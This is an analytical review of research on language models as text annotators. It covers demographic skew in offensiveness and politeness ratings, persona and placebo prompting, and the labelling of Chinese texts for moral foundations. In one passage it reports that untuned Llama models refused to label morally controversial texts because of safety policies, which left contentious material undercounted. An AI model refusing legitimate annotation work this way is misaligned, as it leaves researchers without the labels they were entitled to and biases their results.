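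That exaggeration cannot explain most of the loss in s. If a model started at the overall human mean, a rise of 0.080 would leave it 0.028 above the Black annotators' mean, which is closer than where it started. But when a model's ratings are already above a group's, each further rise of 0.01 lowers s by about 0.01. The loss of 0.074 from a rise of 0.080 therefore suggests that instruct models were already rating these comments as more offensive than Black annotators did. If so, an accurate shift of 0.052 would also have worsened the match.

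The team's own correlations support this. On offensiveness, the more a profile raised a model's ratings, the more alignment the model lost (r = −0.93). On politeness, the models' ratings were too low without a profile, at 0.38 against a human mean of 0.58, and profiles that raised them improved the match. Only five of the 11 profiles on that task moved ratings in the direction of the group's actual difference. The gains for base models are therefore weak evidence that those models contain more information about the groups, because a general correction of their ratings would also produce gains.

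Subtracting one profile's shift from another's separates the two effects by cancelling whatever the shifts have in common. The table gives these differences for the published shifts, again on the scale from 0 to 1.

| Comparison | Task | Real difference | Base models | Instruct models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black minus White | Offensiveness | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Black minus White | Politeness | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
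| Black minus White | Intimacy | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Woman minus man | Offensiveness | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Woman minus man | Politeness | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Woman minus man | Intimacy | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

On offensiveness, base models reproduced the difference between Black and White annotators almost exactly, and instruct models exaggerated it by half. The size of the exaggeration is a rough estimate because the human figure rests on about 30 Black participants. The models seem to do worse on politeness. Black annotators rated the emails as more polite than White annotators did, but both kinds of model gave lower ratings with the "Black" profile than with the "White" one. Instruct models also showed a gender difference on offensiveness that the human ratings did not. These last two errors fit the description of stereotyping, but a general tendency to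 rate too high probably explains more of the lost alignment with Black annotators on offensiveness than stereotyping does.

The stereotypes may come from how people write about identity. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten* (2024) suggests that much of the text mentioning "the Asian person", for instance, is written by outsiders rather than by Asian people. When its researchers asked GPT-4 to answer as members of various groups, many of the answers were closer to outsiders' imitations than to what members wrote.

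Larger instruct models matched human ratings more closely overall (r = 0.85), but across all 23 models, size had almost no relation to the benefit from a profile (r = 0.02). The profile's wording mattered more. When the team replaced the instruction with a short interview in which the annotator states their own race or age, the profile's effect on instruct models became negative for all 16 groups, including White annotators, so the small gains for majority groups disappeared and the losses for minority groups remained.

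### GPT-4o, Claude and placebo profiles

In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) had already tested two commercial models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on the same offensiveness and politeness data. They took three human ratings per text and measured how far each was from the model's label. Because this method compares the model with one person at a time, unequal group sizes do not distort the result.

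On the five-point offensiveness scale, GPT-4o's labels were 0.22 points further from Black annotators' ratings than from White annotators', and Claude's were 0.19 points further. On politeness, the gap was 0.14 for GPT-4o and 0.15 for Claude. Neither model showed a significant gap for Asian annotators or for gender. Occhipinti's team found an average offensiveness gap of 0.023 for instruct models, which is about 0.09 points on the five-point scale, or roughly half the commercial models' gap.

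These gaps are small next to the differences between individuals. All the demographic categories together explained less than 2% of the variation in distance between human and model labels. A greater distance from one group also doesn't prove that a model's labels reflect the other group's views. If Black annotators disagree more among themselves, even a label exactly in the middle of their ratings will be further from them on average. The comparison with one annotator per group has the same weakness.

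Schäfer's team also gave the models placebo profiles, which replaced race and age with height, zodiac sign, house number, favourite colour and a liking for food, sleep or friends. A model that uses demographic information sensibly should respond to race or age but not to house number.

The placebos changed the labels about as much as the real profiles did. On offensiveness, a placebo moved GPT-4o's rating by 0.24 points on average and a demographic profile moved it by 0.19. The figures for Claude were 0.21 and 0.16. On politeness, either one moved GPT-4o's rating by about a quarter of a point, and only Claude's rating moved slightly more with a demographic profile (0.21) than with a placebo (0.19).

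Schäfer and colleagues nevertheless conclude that demographic prompting has more systematic effects than the placebo, because the placebo results did not depend on which height or colour was used. Their figures support this only in places. GPT-4o's average change on offensiveness ranged from 0.20 to 0.28 across the eight heights, nearly as wide a range as across genders. The clearest support comes from Claude on politeness, where the change grew from 0.16 for profiles aged 18 to 24 to 0.26 for those over 65, and no placebo value exceeded 0.21. They ran each experiment only once, so some of these differences may be ordinary variation between runs of the same model.

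The study by Occhipinti's team had no placebo condition, such as profiles with zodiac signs, so some of the shift common to all its profiles could come from adding a profile of any kind. But a placebo effect could not explain the differences between the "Black" and "White" profiles.

### Where profiles have worked better

Other results depend heavily on the task and on how the model uses the profile. *Sociodemographic Prompting is Not Yet an Effective Approach for Simulating Subjective Judgments* (Sun, Choi and colleagues, 2023) tested nine models on the same offensiveness and politeness data. Naming a race helped GPT-3.5 predict Black participants' offensiveness ratings and made no difference to GPT-4. It made both models worse at predicting Black participants' politeness ratings, which fits the reversed politeness row in the table above. All nine models' ratings were also closer to those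 of White participants than to those of Black or Asian participants, but the comparison used group averages, so unequal group sizes probably inflated that gap.

In *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026) tried every combination of the available attributes on five open models. On offensiveness, three models did best with no profile, and race was the only attribute that helped the other two. On toxicity, four of the five improved with profiles of one to three attributes, and none did best with all eight. Some of the toxicity gains may be luck, because eight attributes allow 255 combinations and the best of them will often beat the baseline by chance. *Robust Persona-Aware Toxicity Detection with Prompt Optimization and Learned Ensembling* (2026) also found that profiles usually improved toxicity labels, though not by much for Black women.

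The strongest evidence for using profiles comes from models that reason about them before answering. In *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had models estimate how a broad population would rate a text, then say whether a person with the given profile would differ, and then give a label. Across three offensiveness datasets, one of them Davani's, profiles barely improved predictions of individual ratings but reduced the average squared error for groups from 0.263 to about 0.23. Models given a profile without this reasoning mostly predicted no difference from the general population, while models that reasoned about the profile identified which groups tend to find texts more offensive.

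Much of this gain seems to be another general correction. Without a profile, the models predicted that 37% of texts would offend fewer than a tenth of people, but only 17% did. Profiles of any kind lowered the models' confidence that everyone would agree. Little of the gain was specific to how a group reacted to a particular text, and the models predicted the direction of that group-specific effect less than four percentage points better than chance. Wang's team also averaged its results over all groups, which could hide losses for one of them. However, Occhipinti's models had to answer immediately, so their results may understate what a model can do when it reasons first.

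Training on real annotators' ratings also teaches a model little about groups. When Orlikowski and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on individual ratings together with each person's demographics, its predictions improved for those people. They improved far more when the model got an arbitrary ID number for each annotator, which suggests that a profile leaves out most of what makes one person's ratings differ from another's. Demographics gave almost no benefit for annotators the model had not seen, because it had mostly learned to recognize individuals, some by their unique combination of attributes.

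Profiles also can't correct for how a model reacts to the author of a text. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that every model tested rated the same text as angrier and more toxic in African American English than in standard American English. Telling the model to answer as a Black reader changes the supposed rater but not the dialect of the text.

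Researchers who want to know how Black readers would label their texts therefore have to ask some of them, if only to check the model. They have to check it against each group separately. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, propose replacing one human label per text with a model's and seeing whether agreement on the panel falls. They warn that a model can pass this test on the whole pool of annotators while disagreeing with a smaller group, and suggest running the test within each group as well.

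### What kind of judgement this was

All of the texts in Occhipinti's study were in English, and the models were open ones of up to 70 billion parameters, well behind the strongest models of late 2026. The annotators rated offensiveness, politeness and intimacy, none of which is strictly a moral judgement. A reader can find a crude joke offensive without thinking it wrong to tell, and an impolite email to a colleague breaks a convention more often than a moral rule. Intimacy has even less to do with morality. In instruct models, the White–Black gap was larger on average across politeness and intimacy than on offensiveness, so it would be a mistake to apply the pooled figure of 0.047 to labels for care, loyalty or purity.

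## Two studies that found small or inconsistent demographic skew

Two studies from 2025 argue that model annotators have little general skew. In *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*, Brown, Atreja and colleagues compared three models with individual annotators on four tasks and concluded that under-representing particular groups is not a substantial concern. In *Robustness and Confounders in the Demographic Alignment of LLMs with Human Perceptions*, Alipour, Sen and colleagues found that only one difference, between White and Black annotators, held in all five datasets they examined.

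Both studies provide good evidence that the average gaps are small. The evidence that racial gaps reverse between datasets is weaker, because the main reversal probably comes from how Brown's team classified people who had not been asked about their ethnicity.

### One annotator at a time

Brown's team tested GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Gemini 1.5 Flash on the hate-speech posts from Santy's project, the Reddit comments and workplace emails from Pei and Jurgens, and a sample of comments by Wikipedia editors. Each model labelled the texts using three differently worded prompts, which produced 75,223 labels in total.

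The team counted a model as agreeing with an annotator if it gave exactly the same label. For each model and task, they fitted a logistic regression, which estimates how the chance of agreement changes with one factor while the others stay fixed. The factors were the annotator's gender, race and education, the prompt, and how much the human annotators disagreed about the text. Like Schäfer's comparison with individual annotators, this method does not penalize small groups.

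The table shows whether the models agreed more or less often with each group than with everyone else. Some of the politeness differences were not statistically significant.

| Task | White annotators | Men | College-educated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity (Santy's posts) | less | less | less |
| Offensiveness | more | less (GPT-4o mini only) | less |
| Politeness | more | less | more |
| Toxicity (Wikipedia) | not recorded | more | no clear difference |

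The three models mostly favoured the same groups within a task, but the favoured groups changed between tasks. Brown and colleagues infer that the differences come from the annotators or the task rather than from a bias in the models.

The differences were also small, with published probabilities of agreement by group between 0.46 and 0.55. These appear to be regression coefficients converted into probabilities, so 0.5 would mean no difference between two groups. If so, a model that matched half of one group's ratings would match between 46% and 55% of the other group's.

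Brown's team concludes that sociodemographic prompting can help little when the gaps are already this small, and that it risks introducing stereotypes. They also conclude that using models as annotators spares people from reading hate speech all day, which may outweigh a small loss in representation.

### Five datasets and one consistent gap

Alipour's team collected 219,359 human ratings of offensiveness or hate speech and compared them with labels from GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Solar 10.7B, a smaller open model. The prompts repeated the annotators' question and asked the model to justify its answer. In three of the five datasets, the models' labels tracked the other annotators' average rating at least as well as a typical annotator's ratings did.

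The table gives GPT-4o mini's correlation with the average ratings of White and Black annotators.

| Dataset | What people labelled | Ratings | Ratings per text | White | Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators with Attitudes | Offensiveness, 5 points | 3,349 | 5.3 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| Measuring Hate Speech | Hate speech: yes, no, unclear | 90,174 | 2.3 | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Santy's posts | Hate speech, 3 points | 4,417 | 14.8 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
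| Pei and Jurgens's comments | Offensiveness, 5 points | 12,088 | 8.1 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Social Bias Inference Corpus | Offensive to anyone: yes, maybe, no | 109,349 | 2.5 | 0.59 | 0.45 |

The figure for White annotators was higher in every dataset, and Gemini and Solar showed the same pattern. Other differences varied by dataset. The models tracked women's ratings better than men's in four datasets, but men's better in the Social Bias Inference Corpus. In that corpus, GPT-4o mini also correlated slightly better with Hispanic annotators (0.61) than with White ones, but the order reversed in the two other datasets with enough Hispanic annotators to compare.

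Group size probably explains part of the White–Black gap, as it did in Santy's ratings of everyday conduct. The gap is widest, at 0.25, in the two datasets with the most ratings per text, where the White average draws on several people per text and the Black average often on only one. Assuming each group's ratings were spread evenly over Santy's posts, the reliability correction, using the published counts and agreement figures, raises 0.66 and 0.41 to roughly 0.73 and 0.70. Group size can't explain the whole gap, because the small Hispanic group in the Social Bias Inference Corpus did better than the much larger White group.

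Alipour and colleagues resampled the data to check that the gaps were not due to chance, but resampling leaves the groups as unequal in size as before. Randomly assigning annotators to groups of the same sizes would show how large a gap can arise from group size alone. The gap also depends on how each group's labels are combined. In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Alipour, Sen and colleagues report that when they used each group's majority label instead of its average, Gemini's gap on Santy's posts could plausibly have been zero.

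### What the regressions contained

The team then asked what predicts an exact match between a model and one annotator. The first regression for GPT-4o mini used the annotator's gender and ethnicity and the dataset the text came from. The second added three factors that might create the appearance of a demographic gap:

- **Text difficulty** is how evenly a text's human labels are spread over the available options. If Black annotators happened to receive more disputed posts, a model would match them less often for that reason alone.
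- **Annotator sensitivity** is where a person ranks among those who rated the same text, from least to most offended.
- **Group agreement** is how close a person's rating is to the average of their own gender or ethnic group for that text.

GPT-4o mini matched annotators less often on difficult texts. It more often matched annotators who were more sensitive or closer to their group's average. The sensitivity result fits the idea that developers have tuned these models to treat doubtful content as offensive.

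The first regression had a pseudo-R² of 0.015 and the second 0.213. This statistic is 0 if a regression predicts matches no better than giving every rating the same probability of a match, and 1 if it predicts every match with certainty. Even the 0.015 is not all due to demographics, because the first regression also included the dataset as a predictor, and exact matches are easier on a three-point scale than on a five-point one.

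The three new factors do not account for all of the increase to 0.213 either, because the second regression also included an offensiveness label, which had the largest coefficient. The paper describes this label in one place as the text's and in another as the annotator's own. If it is the annotator's own, the regression was predicting whether a language model's answer matched an annotator's answer that was already one of its inputs, which is much easier when the model often labels text "offensive".

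### Why a low pseudo-R² can hide a large gap

A model can match a small group's ratings much less often than everyone else's with little effect on pseudo-R². Suppose a model matches 65% of White annotators' ratings and only 45% of Black annotators' ratings, and one rating in ten comes from a Black annotator. A regression that predicts matches from annotators' race would have a pseudo-R² of about 0.011. That is lower than Alipour's 0.015, even though few people would call a gap of 20 percentage points negligible.

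The coefficients are a better guide to the size of the gap. In the first regression, they were −0.071 for Black annotators and −0.175 for Asian annotators, relative to White annotators. If GPT-4o mini matched 60% of White annotators' ratings, it would match about 58% of Black annotators' and 56% of Asian annotators'. On the scale Brown's team used, these gaps would be 0.48 and 0.46, which the team considers small. The two studies therefore largely agree on the size of the gap, although Alipour's team warns that models consistently match Black annotators less well and Brown's team plays down the concern.

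It is also unsurprising that human disagreement predicts so much in both studies. If ten readers split 7 to 3, a single label can match at most seven of them, no matter who the other three are.

This applies to both papers because they measure nearly the same thing. Brown's team used label entropy:

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₖ log pₖ)

Here p₁ is the share of annotators who chose the first of K options, p₂ the share who chose the second, and so on. H is 0 when everyone agrees and highest when the labels are evenly spread, and the team rescaled it to account for the number of labels. Alipour's measure of difficulty is H − log K, the same entropy shifted by a constant. In the two datasets that supply 91% of Alipour's ratings, most texts have only two or three ratings, so a single dissenter makes a text look difficult.

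"Difficulty" is also a loaded name, because the quantity reflects differences in values as well as ambiguity. If White and Black readers consistently split over jokes about race, those jokes will count as difficult.

### Whether the controls remove the skew

Brown's team repeated the regressions without entropy, their control for disagreement, because that control could hide a demographic gap if it absorbed disagreement between groups. The results barely changed, as one would expect. Entropy is measured for each text, so a White and a Black annotator who rate the same comment have the same value, and the control can't cancel a difference between them.

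The objection is stronger against Alipour's second regression, because sensitivity and group agreement are characteristics of the annotator. If Black readers find posts that mock Black people more offensive, and a model fails to match their ratings for that reason, then race affects the match through sensitivity. Controlling for sensitivity tests whether a model matches White and Black annotators equally well when they are equally sensitive, but a company that wants to know whose ratings it is reproducing needs the unadjusted gap.

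The controls reduced the size of the Asian coefficient from −0.175 to −0.127 but increased that of the Black coefficient from −0.071 to −0.118. The second change may have occurred because Black annotators rated posts as more offensive, as they did in Pei and Jurgens's data. GPT-4o mini matches sensitive annotators more often, which would have hidden part of the gap until the regression controlled for sensitivity.

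The measure of group agreement could also produce the increase artificially. If only one Black person rated a post, that person's rating is the Black average, so their group agreement is perfect by definition. The regression then predicts an unusually close match with the model, and any shortfall is included in the coefficient for race. The published figures are not enough to tell these explanations apart. The increase also did not occur in every model. Solar's Black coefficient grew in size from −0.073 to −0.177, while Gemini's shrank from −0.035 to −0.025 and was no longer statistically significant.

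### Why two measures can rank groups differently

Alipour's team used both common measures of group alignment and got different rankings. GPT-4o mini's correlation with group averages was higher for Asian than for Black annotators in three of the four datasets that included both. In the exact-match regression, Asian annotators ranked last. Part of the difference may come from pooling the datasets, since the two largest dominate the regression, but the measures can conflict even on identical data.

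The invented ratings below show how. One person from each group rates four texts from 1 (not offensive) to 5 (very offensive).

| Text | Model | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Third | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Fourth | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The model never matches the annotator from group A, but its correlation with that annotator is 1, because correlation ignores a constant difference in strictness. It matches the annotator from group B three times out of four, but the correlation is only 0.13 because of the large miss on the last text. Exact matching counts a one-point miss the same as a three-point miss.

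Averaging is a second source of conflict. If a large group splits 6 to 4 on every post and a model always sides with the majority, the model's labels can follow the group's average closely while contradicting 40% of its members. A small group whose members usually agree might often match the model's labels exactly but have a lower correlation with them, because each of its averages is based on one or two people.

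The right measure depends on what the labels are for. Correlation is enough for someone who only needs to rank comments from mild to severe. A moderator who removes everything above a fixed score also needs the scores themselves to be accurate. *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks* (2026) addresses a third use, estimating each group's average rating. In the invented example, the model's average rating is 2.5, group A's is 3.5 and group B's is 1.75, so by this measure the model does slightly better with group B.

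### Who counted as non-white

The two studies contradict each other most directly on Santy's hate-speech posts. Brown's team found that models agreed less with white annotators, while Alipour's team found that GPT-4o mini correlated most strongly with white annotators. The choice of measure may explain some of this, but the papers also report very different racial makeups for the annotators. Brown's team counts 296 white and 766 non-white people, with 19 missing, which makes the group 28% white, while Alipour's team reports 62%.

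Santy and colleagues asked only people in the United States about their ethnicity and let them skip the question. Their paper records an ethnicity for about 3,100 of the 5,005 hate-speech ratings, and 59% of those came from White annotators. That percentage is close to Alipour's, and far more answers are missing than Brown's 19 people would suggest. Brown's team most likely counted people with no recorded ethnicity as non-white, though this isn't stated in either paper. The totals also differ (1,082 annotators for Brown, 412 for Alipour), perhaps because Santy's website kept collecting ratings.

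If this explanation is right, Brown's result for these posts compares White Americans with a mixture of other Americans and people of every race abroad. The models' greater agreement with the mixture would still be mildly surprising, since it does not fit a simple preference for White Americans, but we could learn little about race from it. The Wikipedia data do not record race, so the only other racial comparisons are for offensiveness and politeness, and on both the models tended to agree more with White annotators. Brown's evidence that the favoured racial group changes with the dataset therefore depends on a doubtful classification.

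The education result for these posts has a similar problem. Brown's text describes 253 annotators as college-educated and 614 as not, but in Santy's data, people with at least a college education gave more than three quarters of the hate-speech ratings for which education level is known. The two categories may have been swapped. If so, the models favoured college-educated annotators on these posts.

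Brown's argument that the models themselves are not biased also relies on their favouring the same groups within each dataset. But models trained on similar text could share a skew. *The Ghost Annotator* suggests that the training text or the task itself could explain the misalignment shared by its Meta and Alibaba models.

Merging all non-White annotators into one category hides differences even where the records are complete. In Alipour's first regression, GPT-4o mini matched Hispanic annotators slightly more often than White ones, and Black and Asian annotators less often. Combining the groups would partly cancel out these differences. Brown's offensiveness data also had only 65 non-White annotators, too few to say much about any one group.

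### Contested texts and other countries

A small average gap can coexist with a large gap on the texts that matter most. If a model matched Black annotators 20 percentage points less often on one post in ten and equally often on the rest, the average gap would be 2 points, about what Alipour's first regression implies. Neither study tested for this. Their regressions estimated one gap for each group across all texts. A useful next step would be to estimate the gap separately for posts on which people disagree.

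The choice of texts can greatly affect how much skew a study finds. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found many polarizing items in two datasets on toxicity and hate speech, but few in DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety. An average gap measured on DICES could easily look reassuringly small because the groups had little to disagree about.

In *Annotation alignment* (2024), Movva, Koh and Pierson used 350 conversations from DICES, each rated by 112 people from ten combinations of race and gender. GPT-4's ratings correlated at 0.59 with the overall average, compared with 0.51 for the median annotator. Even with that many raters, they could not determine whether GPT-4 matched some groups better than others, and they call for larger datasets. A study that finds no significant gap may have too few texts or people to detect one.

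Brown's team concludes that under-representation is not a substantial concern, but it also acknowledges, more cautiously, that four English datasets and three models cannot settle the question of bias. Neither study compared annotators by country, religion or politics, although Santy's data include country and religion, and neither asked anyone to label moral foundations. Their results are useful evidence about race and gender when models label offensive English text, but they are not a reason to expect small gaps when annotators live in different countries or when the labels concern loyalty, authority or sanctity.

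## Chinese texts labelled for moral foundations

Cheng and Hale (2026), in *Beyond English*, compared several ways of labelling Chinese texts with the five moral foundations. The best was a version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, that they had tuned for the task. On sentences from Chinese news sites it scored 0.74 out of 1 overall, with 0.85 on care but only 0.42 on authority and 0.43 on sanctity. Some of its errors followed a pattern. For example, it often labelled texts about duty to one's parents only "care", while Chinese annotators tended to label them "authority".

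This looks like a skew in moral foundations labels that can go unnoticed when the overall score is good. But the news labels come from a few highly educated people and an official list of socialist values, so they may not match how Chinese readers in general would label the same texts.

### Three sets of Chinese texts

The first test set has 90 vignettes, which are short descriptions of people breaking moral rules. Psychologists wrote them in English, a native Chinese speaker translated them, and two more checked that they still made sense in a Chinese setting.

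The second has 1,453 scenarios written by 202 Chinese speakers. The writers started with a particular foundation and described situations that they thought expressed it, so the label came before the text.

The third comes from a collection of 6,994 sentences from four news sites. Three native speakers had annotated the sentences for eight of China's "core socialist values": civility, justice, equality, rule of law, patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship. Cheng and Hale then asked five native speakers with postgraduate degrees to assign the collection's categories of action to moral foundations, and kept the majority's choice. They used a fifth of the collection, about 1,500 sentences, for testing. Care makes up 40% of the labels and sanctity 3%, so about 50 test sentences concern sanctity.

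Every text in the three sets has exactly one correct label, and every text counts as moral.

### Four ways to label them

One approach translated the texts into English with Google Translate and applied existing English tools. Of these tools, Mformer, a classifier trained on English texts with moral foundations labels, did best on the news sentences. A second approach counted words from a Chinese moral dictionary. A third used XLM-T, a multilingual model that Cheng and Hale tuned on English texts with human labels.

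The fourth used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as a model annotator. The prompt described the model as a native Chinese speaker and social science annotator, defined the foundations, and included an instruction to consider the Chinese cultural context. The model could name up to three foundations, or answer "none" or "unknown". An answer counted as correct if any one of its labels matched, so naming several carried little risk.

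Cheng and Hale tested Llama as released, then tuned it on the English texts, then added Chinese machine translations of those texts to the training data. The English labels include those from Trager's American undergraduates. The labels on the Chinese training texts therefore came from people who had read the texts in English.

### How the scores work

The F1 score combines precision and recall. For "authority", precision is the share of the texts a method labelled "authority" that it labelled correctly, and recall is the share of the real authority texts that it found.

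F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If a method labels 20 sentences "authority", gets 10 of them right and misses 30 others, its precision is 0.5, its recall is 0.25 and its F1 is 0.33. The overall score is an average weighted by the number of texts for each foundation, so care counts about twelve times as much as sanctity.

The F1 expected by chance depends on how common a foundation is. About 23% of the news labels are "loyalty", so giving that label to a random 23% of sentences would yield a precision, recall and F1 of about 0.23.

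The table gives F1 scores on the news sentences, using English prompts for Llama.

| Method | Care | Fairness | Loyalty | Authority | Sanctity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.27 |
| Chinese dictionary | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.43 |
| Mformer on translations | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.47 |
| Llama 70B, untuned | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.51 |
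| Llama 8B, untuned | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.06 | 0.53 |
| Llama 8B, tuned on English | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.00 | 0.65 |
| Llama 8B, tuned on English and translations | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.74 |

Every method did best on care. Mformer scored 0.21 on loyalty, which is below chance, but its loyalty labels may still have been better than random, because a classifier that rarely used the label, with a precision of 0.60 and a recall of 0.13, would get the same score. Either way, Mformer's output would be a poor measure of how much loyalty there is in Chinese news.

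XLM-T is missing from the table because its scores are not comparable. Cheng and Hale trained a separate yes-or-no classifier for each foundation, and XLM-T's overall score of 0.63 mostly reflects correct "no" answers, which are easy when most sentences don't express a given foundation. Its average score for "yes" answers alone is 0.31 across the five foundations, compared with 0.36 for Mformer.

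### Sentences without a label

The best Llama model gave a moral label to only 72% of the news sentences, and its score of 0.74 appears to leave out the rest. On the vignettes, one version of Llama labelled 41% of the texts and had a published accuracy of 84%, which is possible only if the calculation excludes unlabelled texts.

Multiplying accuracy by the share of texts labelled gives the share of all texts that each method got right:

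| Method | Vignettes | Scenarios | News |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mformer | 58% | 69% | 50% |
| Llama 8B, untuned | 34% | 65% | 43% |
| Llama 8B, tuned on English and translations | 52% | 45% | 54% |

By this measure, the tuned Llama's advantage over Mformer on the news sentences almost disappears, and Mformer does better on the other two sets. Cheng and Hale's conclusion that language models outperform the other approaches therefore depends heavily on ignoring missing labels. Llama's tendency not to assign labels would be more useful on ordinary text, much of which has no moral content. Its training data included about 29,000 English texts marked as non-moral, which probably made it output "none" more often.

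In a preprint of the study, *Beyond English* (2025), Cheng and Hale report that the untuned Llama models missed more than a quarter of the news labels on average. They attribute this partly to safety policies that led the models to refuse morally controversial texts. If so, the missing labels are not random, and a researcher who drops the unlabelled texts will undercount the most contentious material.

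### What translation loses

Cheng and Hale read 100 randomly chosen errors, concentrating on authority, loyalty and sanctity, and found three kinds of loss in translation. A Chinese phrase for faking an accident to demand compensation kept only its literal meaning in English. An expression for favouring someone became "look towards", which removed the moral point of the sentence. A political euphemism lost the context from which Chinese readers would know that the text was about civil servants.

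Translation can change single words too. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) translated an English list of moral words into other languages and back again. The average similarity between the original and returned words was 0.74 for Chinese, 0.81 for Hindi and 0.68 for Arabic. A low similarity does not always mean that meaning was lost, since a good synonym also lowers it.

Better translation seems to preserve more of a text's moral content. *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language* (Li, Kang and De Bie, 2026) used language models to translate 847 English dilemmas from Reddit into Chinese and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas into English. Five models then scored each version for moral foundations. Scores for the originals and translations correlated at 0.89 for the Reddit dilemmas and 0.83 for the Chinese ones. Because models scored both versions, this check would miss any meaning that models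 overlook in both languages.

Translation is also unlikely to be the main cause of Mformer's 0.21 on loyalty in the news sentences, although Cheng and Hale treat that score as a sign of lost cultural meaning. Mformer scored 0.71 on loyalty in the scenarios by Chinese speakers, which also went through Google Translate. The news sentences must differ in some other way, either in how they express loyalty or in how they were labelled.

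### A dutiful son

Llama worked from the original Chinese and coped better with slang and idioms. Cheng and Hale found that its errors were subtler:

- **Filial piety**, the duty to respect and care for one's elders, was usually "authority" to the annotators and often only "care" to the model.
- **Government and officials** tended to be "loyalty" to the annotators and "authority" or "fairness" to the model.
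- **Corrupt politicians and exemplary civil servants** were frequently a matter of "sanctity" to the annotators, which the model rarely recognized.

They describe these patterns without counting how often each occurred.

Here is an invented sentence of the first kind: "After his father's stroke, Chen left his job in Shenzhen and moved back to the village, where he cooks the old man's meals and still asks his permission before any large purchase." An annotator who sees a son honouring a parent's higher position will choose "authority". A model that gives more weight to the cooking and the illness will choose "care". Both labels are defensible. Under the lenient scoring rule, "care and authority" would have counted as correct, so an error here means that the model left out authority altogether.

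Suppose a model labels 100 news sentences, with the moral foundations in roughly the same proportions as in the real collection. Seventeen of the sentences are about authority, and ten of those concern filial piety. The model labels those ten "care" and the other 90 correctly.

| Foundation | Annotators' labels | Model's labels | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | 40 | 50 | 0.89 |
| Loyalty | 23 | 23 | 1.00 |
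| Authority | 17 | 7 | 0.58 |
| Fairness | 17 | 17 | 1.00 |
| Sanctity | 3 | 3 | 1.00 |

The model labels 90% of the sentences correctly and has an overall F1 of 0.88, but it never labels filial piety as authority. Care still scores well because ten wrong sentences make little difference to a category of 40. A researcher using these labels would conclude that authority appears in 7% of the sentences instead of 17%. Labelling more sentences would not correct this estimate, because the errors all go in the same direction.

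The first two patterns may be explained by a distinction that Li and colleagues mention, between the Confucian ideas of *xiào*, duty to family, and *zhōng*, loyalty to institutions. Someone who thinks in these terms could easily label obedience to a father "authority" and service to the state "loyalty", but moral foundations theory counts deference to either the father or the state as authority.

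### Two bilingual annotators

Li's team also compared models with people directly. The five models scored every dilemma from −2 to +2 on six foundations, with fairness split into equality and proportionality. The team used the models' median score. Two of the authors, both fluent in English and Chinese, scored 20 of the stories in both languages without seeing the models' scores.

The table gives agreement as weighted kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), which penalizes a two-point difference twice as much as a one-point difference.

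| Foundation | Between the two people | Between people and models |
|---|---|---|
| Care | 0.90 | 0.41 |
| Authority | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Proportionality | 0.64 | 0.00 |
| Sanctity | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Loyalty | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Equality | 0.47 | 0.38 |

The two people agreed fairly well with each other on authority, and the models agreed with them much less. This fits Cheng and Hale's result, but the models agreed with the people even less on loyalty and proportionality. The drop from human-human to human-model agreement was also slightly larger on care than on authority.

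Li and colleagues draw a more reassuring conclusion, partly because the models came within one point of the average human score on 78% to 93% of cases, depending on the foundation. That is an easy standard to meet on this scale, since a model that always answered 0 would be within one point of every score from −1 to +1. But the team deliberately chose many difficult stories, so agreement on typical ones is probably higher. The figures also combine the English and Chinese versions, so they can't be used to tell whether the models had particular trouble with Chinese.

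### Whose Chinese reading?

Cheng and Hale's news labels are an odd standard for measuring cultural skew. The five graduates assigned moral foundations to categories of action, not to individual sentences. If they assigned a patriotic category to loyalty, every sentence in it was labelled "loyalty", including one about an official who treats residents fairly. A model that answered "fairness" for that sentence would be marked wrong, even if most Chinese readers agreed with it. The apparent habit of treating corruption as a matter of sanctity could also come from labelling whole categories.

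The preprint says that converting core values into foundations may have lost some cultural information, but the published paper omits this. The published paper says that annotators often disagreed, and that the same person might label the same text differently at different times. It gives no score for a second group of Chinese annotators on the same sentences, so it is hard to know how much higher than 0.42 a human could have scored on authority.

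The sources also matter because they include a national website on cultural and ethical conduct and a youth site for patriotic news. Stories about model citizens and devoted officials are probably more common there than in everyday conversation.

The scenarios written by 202 Chinese speakers are a useful comparison because they draw on far more people and don't rely on a list of state values. The best Llama model scored 0.76 on authority and 0.69 on sanctity for these scenarios, well above its news scores. Part of the improvement must come from the task, since people trying to illustrate authority will write clear examples of it. The model also left 45% of the scenarios unlabelled. Still, the result makes it doubtful that Llama is generally unable to recognize what Chinese speakers mean by authority.

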